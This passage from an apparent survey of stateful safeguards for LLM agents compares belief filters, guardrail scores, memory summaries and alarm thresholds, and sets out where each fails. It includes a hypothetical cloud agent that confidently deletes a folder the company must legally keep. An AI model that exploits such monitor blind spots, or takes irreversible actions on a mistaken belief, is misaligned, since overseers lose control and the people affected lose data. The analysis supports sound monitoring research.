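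The simple version of conversational risk accumulation uses fixed rules, so the same transcript should always get the same score. That score can still measure the wrong thing, because one of the rules identifies refusals by keyword, and its results matched a safety model's on only 11.5% of 200 test turns. DreamGuard's calculation includes a random draw at each step, so its scores could vary between runs unless the operator fixes the seed.

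Vatsa and Eiers come closest to testing repeatability. Their system handles simulated customers whose phones don't work. Simple rules turn each conversation into a few facts, such as what the problem is and which checks are left. A standard algorithm works out in advance the best move for every combination of facts, and code makes that move without calling the model. The model handles only the turns that the rules don't cover. With this system, Qwen3.8-27B solved 96% of tasks, up from 29% on its own.

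One set of tasks used faults that had never appeared in the training data, and each task was run three times. With the controller, the model solved nearly all of the tasks on all three attempts, compared with fewer than half on its own. Part of this improvement comes from greater accuracy alone, since a system that succeeds on 96% of independent attempts will succeed three times in a row 88% of the time. Still, a support centre cares about getting a working phone every time, and the gain on that measure was large.

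Putting the solved policy in the model's prompt made the model more accurate than it was alone, but having code carry out the policy worked better. This agrees with the earlier finding that models often state a sensible probability and then fail to act on it.

The phone system stores facts rather than probabilities, and most of its actions are harmless questions. A customer can say whether airplane mode is on, but the cloud agent's user may not know whether anyone else needs the folder. The cloud agent's code would therefore have to work with uncertain readings, which are the source of the noise.

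### When a wrong entry stays

A stored belief can preserve a mistake that a fresh reading would have corrected. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) gives an example from a test with simulated household robots. One agent messaged that it was exploring the office and would carry objects to the bed. The model updating the beliefs recorded that the bed was in the office.

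In Dixon's filter, such errors fade if later readings are good. Suppose the cloud agent's belief is 0.20 and a misreading of 0.95 raises it to 0.57. Four correct readings of 0.3 then bring it back down to 0.22. The number of turns recovery takes depends on η and the assumed chance of change, and the operator can calculate it beforehand.

Other designs may never recover from an error by themselves. In *Stateful Guardrails*, the measure of disclosed information can't fall if the code only adds entries, so one mistaken entry raises the score for the rest of the conversation. The paper suggests letting old entries decay. Mistaken entries are a practical concern because harmless questions about public figures such as Marie Curie sometimes scored higher than attempts to collect details about a private person.

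A written summary has no fixed rate of decay, because at each checkpoint the model may repeat an old suspicion, soften it or drop it. The summary is itself a noisy judgement, and it becomes part of the next prompt, so any variation in it can affect every later judgement. The Fujitsu trust agent has this weakness, and OpenAI's summaries may too. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI's averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary of a user's state of mind could make ChatGPT too cautious, or not cautious enough, in a later conversation, and the user couldn't see why. Keeping summaries only for a set period limits the damage.

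A tester could measure the noise in a summary the same way as the noise in written reasoning, by generating several summaries of one conversation and scoring the same later message several times with each summary.

### When the true situation isn't on the list

Dixon's filter can only assign probability to situations that someone listed in advance. Suppose nobody uses the folder, but the company has a legal duty to keep it. The cloud agent's list contains only "in use" and "not in use". As evidence accumulates that no program needs the folder, the probability of "in use" correctly falls towards zero, and the agent deletes the folder every time the conversation is run.

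The stored probabilities don't reveal such a case. Dixon proposes a measure called Belief-at-Risk, which is the product of three terms: the uncertainty of the belief, one plus the amount it has just changed, and the average loss in the worst 5% of recent days. When the belief is certain, its uncertainty is zero, so the measure is also zero, however bad the consequences of being wrong. Dixon notes that a confident but mistaken agent can be dangerous, but this formula doesn't detect one.

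LProp can include a leftover category for answers that aren't among its candidates. The cloud agent could have a similar category, "some other reason to keep the folder", and ask for confirmation whenever it is more than slightly probable. The safeguard depends on the model detecting when a message fits none of the named situations. Vatsa and Eiers's system passes any state it hasn't seen to the language model, which keeps the system flexible but returns the hardest cases to the component with the unstable judgement. For an irreversible deletion, passing such cases to a person would be safer.

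The thresholds may not transfer to new situations either. DreamGuard sets its threshold from each safe run's highest score across all steps, which properly accounts for repeated checks. It raised false alarms on 3.7% of other safe runs from the same benchmark, but with the same threshold the rate was between 9.8% and 29.4% on three other benchmarks. An operator who moves a stored belief and its policy to a new kind of work would need to set the threshold again using examples from that work.
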